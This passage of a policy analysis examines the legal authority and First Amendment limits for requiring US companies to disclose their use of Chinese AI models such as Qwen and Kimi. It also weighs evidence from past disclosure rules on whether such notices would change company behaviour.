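| Consumer protection | Most businesses, but not banks or airlines | Mainly where customers would otherwise be misled | Individual cases, or a slow rulemaking |
| Federal contract terms | Contractors and subcontractors | Doubtful beyond the contract work | New procurement rules, normally after comments |
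| New act of Congress | Whomever Congress chooses | Yes, within the First Amendment | Both houses and the president's signature |

### Emergency economic powers

A president who wanted to act quickly would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section applies it to property in which a foreign country or citizen has "any interest". An account with Moonshot would surely qualify. Alibaba has a looser connection to the copies of Qwen that Airbnb uses, since Airbnb never paid for them, but the government could argue that Alibaba keeps an interest through its licence. That argument is weaker for a heavily retrained model such as Thomson-1.

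IEEPA is well suited to finding out which companies use which Chinese models, because it lets the president require people to keep full records and provide "complete information" under oath about property in which a foreigner has an interest. In January 2025 the Treasury began using IEEPA to make Americans report certain investments in Chinese AI companies. A similar order could make DoorDash list its 25 Chinese model families, which would largely address the House chairmen's complaint that nobody can track the models.

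Those reports go to the government, though, and the section does not mention notices to the public. A government lawyer could point instead to the president's power to "direct and compel" dealings in foreign property. The government could also prohibit Chinese models and then license continued use by anyone who posts a notice. The text supports this approach more clearly because it mentions licences, but the approach starts with the ban that officials wanted to avoid.

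The Supreme Court recently read these powers narrowly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), where six of the nine justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs. Congress had listed nine specific actions, such as blocking and prohibiting, and the majority reasoned that it would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to allow them. A company challenging a notice could similarly argue that Congress considered disclosure and provided for reports under oath, but not public notices.

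The ruling may help companies less than it first appears. The justices relied heavily on the Constitution giving Congress the power to tax, and a notice raises no money. Three of the six also applied the major questions doctrine, under which the president needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic and political importance, but a one-line notice on Airbnb's website would hardly count as such a measure.

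IEEPA also has an exemption that bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials" in any format. The law's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Airbnb could argue that published model weights qualify because they are a file of numbers that anyone can download. The government would answer that a model is a working tool, more like software than a film, and that requiring a notice doesn't stop anyone from importing it. No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

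The procedure is fast but awkward for this plan. Officials wanted something that would not anger Beijing, but this would begin with Trump formally describing Chinese AI as an extraordinary threat. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, or rely on an existing emergency, such as the one Trump declared in 2019 over foreign technology. He must then immediately tell Congress why the threat qualifies and which countries he is acting against, and report again every six months.

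Enforcement might also be weak. The maximum civil penalty in the U.S. Code is $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A free download has no transaction value, so the fixed amount would apply. Airbnb could easily afford that fine, but it could face criminal charges if prosecutors could prove the violation was wilful.

### Commerce Department rules on foreign technology

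The Commerce Department has rules that fit Chinese AI more closely. Trump's 2019 order lets it review transactions in information technology from companies that are controlled by, or under the jurisdiction of, foreign adversaries, which include China. "Transactions" include use, so the rules could apply to Airbnb as well as its suppliers. If the department finds an undue or unacceptable risk, it can prohibit the transaction or allow it on conditions. It used these powers to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky in 2024 and to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars in January 2025.

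A public notice could be one of the conditions, but the department would be stretching a power meant for making risky transactions safer, since telling guests about Qwen does not make it safer. The department would also have to show a serious risk, which is hard to do for a US-hosted model that answers questions about door codes. And because these rules are based on IEEPA, companies could again invoke the exemption for informational materials.

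The department would normally need a formal rulemaking to regulate a whole class of products. The rulemaking on cars took almost eleven months. Agencies can sometimes skip public comment when a rule involves foreign affairs, but a court may throw out the rule if it rejects that justification. Issuing non-binding guidance would be quicker than making a rule.

### Investors, customers and contractors

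The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regularly requires companies to disclose information they would rather keep private. Its rules would cover publicly traded companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, but not a private start-up. Public companies already have to report risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. A large company's use of Chinese AI would rarely qualify, because few investors would sell their shares over a customer-service chatbot that costs so little to run.

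A rule that covered every use would need a purpose connected with investors, and discouraging Chinese technology is not obviously one. The SEC would also have to study the costs carefully. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the SEC could constitutionally make companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. But it threw out the rule because the SEC had not properly weighed the costs or answered public comments.

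The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. If a company advertised "all-American AI" and ran it on Qwen, the FTC could act under existing law. Punishing a company that simply didn't disclose its model would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that the omission misled customers about something that mattered to them. Anysphere came closer to deception when it credited Composer 2's improvement to its own training and left out Kimi. But a case against Anysphere would not bind other companies, such as Airbnb, and to issue a general rule the FTC would need evidence that the deception was widespread, which could take years to assemble.

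The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan House bill, would define the FTC's job more clearly. It would have the agency set disclosure requirements for developers of high-impact models, covering where their training data came from and how they trained the models, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). Those requirements might apply to Anysphere, but not to a company such as Airbnb that only uses other people's models.

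The government could not easily use the law behind "Made in China" labels on shirts to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. That law covers imported "articles", and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that digital files are not articles under another part of the same act.

The government can legally demand more of companies that want its money. Its contracts could include the House chairmen's proposals, which Smalley lists, to require an AI bill of materials or bar Chinese models from contract work. However, a contractor could tell its federal customer about Composer 2 without telling the public, and a contract term that required a notice on the company's commercial website would be much riskier legally. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a condition that made health groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal AIDS money, because it governed what the groups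 said outside the funded programme.

### A new act of Congress

Congress could pass a law that covers both listed companies and private start-ups. It could define a Chinese model, decide where the notice must appear, choose an agency to enforce the rule and set the penalties. Such a law would remove nearly all the doubts about IEEPA, but both houses would have to pass it.

The closest bills so far do not address disclosure. In April, Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative, proposed that the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions on them. According to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), his draft cites the Commerce Department's blacklist and IEEPA. It targets the developers and does not appear to impose any requirements on American companies that use their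 models.

The open-source bill that The Star described is much safer constitutionally, because the government itself would warn people about Chinese models and would not make Airbnb say anything.

### When the government can make a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. For example, a public school cannot force a pupil to recite the Pledge of Allegiance (Congressional Research Service, *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements*). Courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to tell its customers facts about what it sells.

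How lenient a court would be depends on which of three tests it applies. Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. Under it, the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and the government rarely wins. Intermediate scrutiny, often called *Central Hudson* after the case it comes from, applies to commercial speech. The government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

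The easiest test for the government to pass comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. A required statement now passes the test if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that most disclosure laws survive when courts apply this test, so companies put much of their effort into arguing that it does not apply.

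*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) gave companies that might challenge a disclosure rule a stronger argument. California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". But the Court said it was not questioning factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

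The nearest precedent for a disclosure rule is *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld mandatory labels telling shoppers where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The labels were not meant to correct a deception, but the court held that *Zauderer* covered other aims too. In upholding the labels, the judges cited the long history of origin labels, shoppers' interest in the information and its possible use in an outbreak of food poisoning.

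A year later the same court decided *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), which concerned minerals from the war zone in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to state in their SEC filings and on their websites that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The judges struck down that requirement by two votes to one but left most of the reporting rule in place. They held that *Zauderer* covered only advertising and product labels, so it did not apply to the statement, and that the phrase implied moral guilt for the war. In an earlier round of the case, the majority had objected that the requirement made a company "confess blood on its hands".

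Courts have ruled differently on required disclosures since *NIFLA*. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose users to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Later panels of the court rejected cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated required disclosures about drug prices as commercial speech and overturned a judgment for the industry, but did not choose between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*.

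The closest case about AI so far is xAI's challenge to a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they helped people compare AI models. But he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, because the law was not meant to correct misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI might still win. xAI's appeal was pending in June.

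The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, urges the Supreme Court to confine *Zauderer* to deceptive advertising or overrule it. This is a minority view among judges, but if the Court adopted it, even a plain notice about Qwen would have to pass a harder test. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure Requirements under the First Amendment* points out that the government might then need more evidence of the problem it was trying to solve.

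### Two notices for the same help chat

Suppose Congress is choosing between two notices for Airbnb's help chat. The first reads, "Some answers come from Qwen, an AI model developed by Alibaba." The second reads, "Warning: this service uses Chinese AI, which may expose you to a foreign threat."

The first notice has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. It states a fact Airbnb knows about its own service, so it resembles the meat label much more than the clinics' notice. Airbnb could argue that China is as controversial a subject as abortion. But the notice contains no opinion about China, and many ordinary origin labels name countries that Americans argue about.

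The weak point in the case for required disclosure is the government's interest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief National Retail Federation v. James Second Circuit* (January 2026) opposes a New York law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price. It argues that "mere consumer curiosity" is not enough. A guest who needs help with a faulty door code may have no reason beyond curiosity to know that the company uses Qwen. The government would have a stronger argument if it cited the political slant that its own testers found in some Chinese models, or customers' interest in knowing who can read their messages. If it chose the second reason, the notice should also name the company that hosts the model.

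Where the disclosure appears could matter as much as its wording. A notice in the chat window looks like a product label. The plan Reuters described would put the disclosure on the company's website, where it would look more like the conflict-minerals statement, which the D.C. Circuit held that *Zauderer* did not cover. Opponents could well challenge a federal rule in that court.

A rule that covered internal uses would be harder to defend. Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they helped customers compare products. DoorDash's customers don't buy its code reviews, so a court might decide that a notice about the AI used in them was not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny.

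The warning would probably fail in court. "May expose you to a foreign threat" is a judgement, and it is disputed when Alibaba receives no data from the chat. The warning resembles the cancer warnings that the Ninth Circuit rejected, and like the conflict-minerals statement, it makes a company denounce its own product. Under *Central Hudson*, the government would need evidence that guests face the threat and a reason why a milder notice, such as the first one, would not be enough.

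### The trouble with "name and shame"

If the government openly said that it aimed to shame companies, even the plain notice could be at legal risk. In the conflict-minerals case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that making a company "publicly condemn itself" might change behaviour more effectively than a government statement would, but the majority thought this made the requirement "more constitutionally offensive, not less so".

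However, judges care who stated the aim. xAI cited an official analysis of the bill to argue that California's real purpose was to root out bias in AI. Bernal was not persuaded, because the remark came from a supporter's testimony and the law did not require any statement about bias. Three anonymous sources in a Reuters story should count for even less. Bessent's remark about counterfeit goods is on the record, and a company's lawyers would quote it if his department wrote the rule.

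An agency's rule would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than a law passed by Congress, because an agency has to give honest reasons for its rules. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, finding it contrived. The Treasury could lose for the same reason if it claimed that its rule was meant to inform Airbnb's guests while its files showed that it wanted Airbnb to drop Qwen.

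If the government admitted the aim, a judge could still ask why it did not publish a warning itself, or compile its own list of users from companies' reports, an alternative the D.C. Circuit raised in the conflict-minerals case. The judge might also ask why Airbnb should have to post a notice when, as AsiaOne noted, a federal website had used an Alibaba model too.

The government's strongest answer would be that people cannot choose American AI unless they know which AI is American. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that customers often cannot find this out for themselves. If disclosure leads some guests to leave Airbnb, they are acting on accurate information, as shoppers do when they put back imported beef. Brett Kavanaugh, who was on the D.C. Circuit for the meat case and now sits on the Supreme Court, wrote that supporting American farmers and ranchers was a good enough reason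 for the labels. He also thought the government had avoided giving that reason for fear of trouble abroad.

This answer works for a notice that names the model, but not for one that warns of a threat. It would be most convincing if Congress passed the rule and said openly that it wanted to let buyers favour American products. A rule that survives in court might still be repealed after a trade challenge. The D.C. Circuit upheld the meat labels in 2014, but Canada and Mexico won a challenge to them at the World Trade Organization, and Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork in 2015.

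## Whether disclosure would change what companies do

A disclosure rule would probably persuade some companies to drop Chinese models, mainly those that sell software to cautious businesses. It would be much less likely to drive many guests away from Airbnb. Earlier disclosure rules did little to change what people bought, with restaurant hygiene grades as the main exception. Some still changed what companies did, because managers and suppliers reacted to the rule without waiting for customers to react.

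### From a notice to a decision

A "name and shame" rule works only if several things happen in turn. The company has to know which models it uses and report them accurately. Somebody has to read the notice, disapprove of the company's choice and be able to act on that. The company then has to expect to lose more from that reaction than it saves by using the Chinese model. Readers may also draw a different conclusion from the one officials intended. *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* (Maciá, 2023) found this problem in an earlier rule.

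The final effect can be very small because fewer people remain at each step. Suppose 2 per cent of a company's customers see the notice, a quarter of those mind, and a fifth of those who mind leave. The company would lose one customer in a thousand. These figures are invented, but they aren't obviously pessimistic for a line on a website.

A notice is unlikely to influence the Airbnb guest with the faulty door code, who has already paid and is standing outside the flat. To act on it, the guest would have to remember it months later and book elsewhere. Disclosure could influence a bank choosing a coding tool much more, because its purchasing department can ask every vendor which models it uses, refuse Chinese ones and write the refusal into the contract.

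Investors would probably ignore a notice that a company uses Chinese AI for a cheap customer service chatbot. An insurer that covers cyberattacks might charge the company more, but it could ask about Chinese AI on its application form and wouldn't need a public notice.

Congress and journalists would certainly read the notices, and three companies have already faced their attention. Airbnb was still using Qwen in November, almost seven months after the House chairmen sent it a letter. Anysphere named its base model under public pressure but did not give up Kimi. Three companies are a tiny sample, and others may have quietly dropped Qwen or decided against it to avoid a similar letter.

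### What happened with conflict minerals

The conflict minerals rule is the closest precedent. A 2010 law required American-listed companies to find out whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. From 2014 the companies had to publish yearly reports. The minerals remained legal, and the law's sponsors hoped that consumers and investors would put pressure on the companies.

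Many companies could not trace their minerals. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), by Congress's auditors, examined a sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. An estimated 62 per cent of the companies that investigated their sources in depth still could not say where the minerals came from. Globalstar, a company in Maciá's data, heard back from 63 of its 66 suppliers, but 32 of them said they did not know the source.

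Investors did not punish companies that reported bad news. Maciá sorted more than 3,800 reports from 2014 to 2016 by how likely it seemed that a company's minerals had helped to fund the conflict. Share prices rose about 0.5 per cent more than expected around reports that suggested a high risk, and fell about 1 per cent around those that suggested a low one. Revenue also fell by 2.6 per cent in the quarter after a low-risk report, while high-risk reports had no clear effect on it.

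Maciá suggests that readers took an admission of risk as a sign of honesty. That may be true of some investors, but few shoppers are likely to have read these filings, so something else about the companies probably explains the fall in revenue. Either way, the study found no sign of the penalty the law relied on.

Evidence from a smaller set of companies gives supporters of disclosure some encouragement. The Responsible Sourcing Network, a non-profit group, read the reports of large companies in the most exposed industries and scored their efforts out of 100. Each extra point was associated with 2.7 per cent more quarterly revenue. If higher scores caused the increase, a ten-point improvement would raise sales by more than a quarter, which is hard to believe. A more modest interpretation is that people respond better to a score from someone who has read the reports than to the reports themselves.

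Companies nevertheless changed where they bought their minerals. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) found that companies gradually bought from more smelters that auditors had certified as conflict-free, and were more likely to do so when more people had downloaded their reports. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) reports that exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from the region fell by 76 per cent, about as much as a 25 per cent tariff would have reduced them.

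The likely explanation is that smelters wanted to keep their American customers and found it easier to avoid central Africa than to prove that a particular mine was clean. Similarly, if a few large banks told their software vendors not to use Chinese AI models, a vendor might drop Qwen from its whole product to avoid maintaining two versions, even if the public never read a notice.

The rule also produced useful information. Companies' reports identified 1,041 smelters and refiners. Officials had previously known of about 180. Smelters matter because melting destroys the evidence of where a metal came from. For AI, hosting companies such as Fireworks are a similar place to look for where a model came from.

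It is much less clear whether the rule helped people in Congo. Baik and colleagues found that after reporting began, conflicts in the mining regions of the covered countries fell by about 35 per cent relative to other regions. GAO found that violence in eastern Congo had not fallen and had spread somewhat around small gold mines, though the Securities and Exchange Commission disputed parts of the analysis. According to a World Bank blog post, one estimate is that the law roughly doubled how often conflict occurred in Congo, but this result is uncertain because it comes from comparing one country with many others.

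The studies measure different things. Baik and colleagues counted from the first reports in 2014 and used large industrial mines across Africa for their main result, while the estimate of a doubling starts from the law's passage in 2010. GAO looked at eastern Congo up to 2022. But both GAO and Baik and colleagues found signs of trouble near gold mines, and gold is the easiest of the four minerals to smuggle. Pressure on the other three seems to have pushed armed groups towards gold, which buyers could not trace.

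The effects on trade may also be hard to reverse. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock* (2025) found that the market did not become flexible again when the rule was relaxed, but only when a surge in demand in 2019 forced buyers to diversify. American manufacturers want the rule abolished because of its cost and limited results, according to Supply Chain Connect's *New Call to Reverse the Conflict Minerals Disclosure Mandate*, while supporters credit it with better certification and more transparency.

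### Restaurants, factories and meat

Restaurant grades are the best evidence that customers can respond to a notice. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the A, B or C grade from their last hygiene inspection. Revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent to 83 per cent by 2003.

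Later evidence does not support the more famous claim, that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the original five years of hospital data to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so illness was already falling. The original method gave the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

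Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue or inspection scores, so those still stand. In a survey reported in Food Safety Magazine, inspection agencies that graded restaurants had 61 per cent fewer outbreaks on average than those that did not. But agencies that choose to grade restaurants may also be better run or better funded.

A line about Qwen on Airbnb's website would have few of the advantages of a restaurant grade. Diners see the card at the door, when they can still walk away, and it concerns their own health. They can also compare it with the card next door. In Los Angeles, the grades affected revenue mostly by rewarding good restaurants rather than punishing bad ones. The plan Reuters described offers no equivalent of an A, because a company that avoids Chinese models would have nothing to post.

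The Toxics Release Inventory shows how numbers can embarrass companies even if most customers never see them. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release. When the government first published the figures in 1989, the publicly traded companies in them lost an average of about $4 million each in market value that day, according to the economist James Hamilton. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over the following decade.

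Other pollution laws were tightening at the same time. Factories also estimated their own releases, so some of the reported fall probably didn't happen. But the figures still let reporters rank the worst polluters in a state and let managers promise to cut releases by a tenth. A disclosure that says only "We use Chinese AI" allows neither, because it doesn't distinguish DoorDash's 25 model families from a single trial of Qwen.

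Origin labels on meat come closest to the proposed notice in what they tell people. In surveys and experiments, American shoppers often said they would pay more for American beef. But when the economists Mykel Taylor and Glynn Tonsor looked at supermarket sales, they found no sign that demand had changed after the labels became compulsory in 2009.

The labels seem to have had more effect on meatpackers. Keeping Canadian and Mexican animals separate from American ones cost money, which gave packers a reason to buy only American animals. This incentive was central to the trade complaint that Canada and Mexico won. A company that had to track the Chinese models in all its products might likewise find it simpler to ban them.

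On balance, the AI plan most resembles the conflict minerals rule. Both concern an ingredient that customers cannot see and that may come from a supplier's supplier, and both use embarrassment to discourage something legal. The main difference favors the AI plan, because a company like Airbnb knows that it runs Qwen, whereas a phone maker may be many steps away from the mine. Companies don't have that direct knowledge of products they buy from vendors.

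### How people react to notices about AI

Telling customers that they are dealing with AI can greatly reduce sales. In a field experiment published by Xueming Luo and colleagues in 2019, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as well as skilled staff when customers did not know what it was. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80 per cent.

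This is unusually good evidence because the study measured what people bought. But those customers learned in the first seconds of an unwanted call that a machine had replaced a person. An Airbnb guest using a help chat probably already knows that software is answering, and would learn from the notice only which company made it. People have also become far more used to chatbots since 2019.

More recent work had similar results but measured attitudes rather than behavior. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for their work. People who report less trust on a questionnaire may not cancel a booking. The experiments also compare AI with no AI, so they cannot show whether Qwen would bother people more than an OpenAI model.

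No published experiment appears to have tested whether customers leave a company after learning that it uses a Chinese model. Americans' use of openly Chinese apps suggests that many would stay. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025, when its Chinese origin was widely reported. In 2023 half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they supported a ban on TikTok, yet the app kept a huge American audience. However, supporters of the ban may not have been TikTok users, and neither case shows how a bank would treat a supplier that uses a Chinese model.

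Surveys can also understate how much people will respond to a disclosure. In cities that don't display restaurant inspection results, people tell researchers that they don't much care about them, according to Nation's Restaurant News, but Los Angeles diners changed where they ate once the results were posted. A poll on whether Americans mind Chinese AI would therefore be weak evidence of what a notice would do. A better test would be to show the notice to a random group of a company's customers and compare their renewal rate with that of the other customers.

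### When a company would drop the model

This example uses assumed figures. A start-up that sells software to other businesses has $20 million a year in revenue and keeps half of it after the direct costs of serving customers, so losing 1 per cent of its business would cost it $100,000 a year. Using Qwen instead of a closed American model saves it $400,000 a year. Replacing Qwen would cost $300,000 in engineering and testing, or $100,000 a year spread over three years.

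Replacing Qwen would therefore cost $500,000 a year in all, counting the lost saving. The start-up should keep Qwen and post the notice unless it expects the notice to cost it more than that:

($400,000 + $100,000) ÷ $10,000,000 = 5 per cent of its business

Companies might also be able to avoid the notice by buying a product with the Chinese model built in. Suppose a vendor offers the start-up a finished product that runs on Qwen, for $150,000 a year more than the start-up spends now. If the rule exempts models inside purchased products, the start-up could buy it and keep using Qwen without disclosing it.

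| Business lost because of the notice | Yearly cost of keeping Qwen and posting | Cheapest choice if bought products are exempt | Cheapest choice if they are covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | Keep Qwen and post | Keep Qwen and post |
| 1% | $100,000 | Keep Qwen and post | Keep Qwen and post |
| 3% | $300,000 | Buy through the vendor | Keep Qwen and post |
| 8% | $800,000 | Buy through the vendor | Replace Qwen |

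If bought products are exempt, the start-up never replaces Qwen, however strongly its customers object. Stronger objections only give it more reason to hide the model. Extending the disclosure rule to bought products would therefore change its behaviour more than a sterner notice would.

If one bank provides a tenth of the start-up's revenue, an even chance of losing that bank is enough to bring the expected loss to 5 per cent of revenue.

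A cheaper American model would also lower the threshold, so the same notice would persuade more companies to switch. If the start-up could use one that cost only $100,000 a year more than Qwen, replacing Qwen would cost $200,000 a year in all, and a 2 per cent loss of business would justify it.

The break-even point is much lower for a large consumer company. Suppose a travel platform has $10 billion in revenue, also keeps half of it, and faces the same saving and switching cost for one help chat. Losing just 0.01 per cent of its business would cost it as much as replacing Qwen. Losing one customer in a thousand, as in the earlier illustration, would cost it $5 million a year, ten times as much.

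On these figures, a company like Airbnb should drop Qwen at the first sign of trouble. It has not, which suggests that it expects almost no guests to leave or has reasons besides price to use Qwen. No company could distinguish a 0.01 per cent loss from normal variation in its sales, so the decision would depend on how nervous its managers and lawyers were.

### How the rule could misfire

Embarrassment puts the most pressure on companies when few of them face it. The House chairmen could investigate three companies closely, but they could not write to thousands. If every product built on Qwen or Kimi carried a notice, customers might conclude that using Chinese AI was normal, and companies could worry less about being singled out.

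California requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that may cause cancer. Businesses post these warnings very widely, because an unnecessary warning costs less than a lawsuit over a missing one, and most people ignore them. A company unsure of its suppliers could do the same with AI and announce that its products "may include models from developers around the world", which would be true of almost any software company.

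Favourable disclosures can become just as uninformative. NBC 7 San Diego found that 96.4 per cent of restaurants in Los Angeles County had an A, so the grade no longer helps diners choose between most of them.

The absence of a notice could mislead people more seriously. In Maciá's data, companies that appeared free of conflict minerals scored 22 points lower for their checks than others, probably because many had not investigated thoroughly. A company with no AI notice might have avoided Chinese models, or it might never have asked its vendors. Customers would probably trust it more than a rival that had checked and disclosed that it used Chinese models.

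Some companies would hide their use. According to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, about a quarter of the fall in mineral exports came from traders sending minerals through places with secretive legal systems, and this diversion was greatest near the most violent areas. An AI company could similarly buy Kimi from a foreign reseller that had renamed it.

Companies that hide their use of a Chinese model could put customers' data at greater risk. Airbnb now chooses which American providers run its copies of Qwen. If it switched to a vendor's product to avoid a notice, the Chinese model would disappear from the public record, and Airbnb might no longer know where guests' messages went.

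Companies would be more tempted to hide their use of Chinese AI if enforcement were weak. The number of companies filing mineral reports fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Mergers explain part of the fall, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies saw little chance of being punished for not filing. Without a penalty, the AI plan would mostly get disclosures from companies already willing to talk about the models they use.

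The notices could even help sell Chinese models. A small business that had never considered Qwen might see that Airbnb trusts it with customer service and decide it must be good enough. Alibaba would get a public list of well-known American customers without paying for advertising. A software vendor competing on price could use the notice as a selling point by putting "powered by Qwen" next to a monthly fee well below its rivals'.
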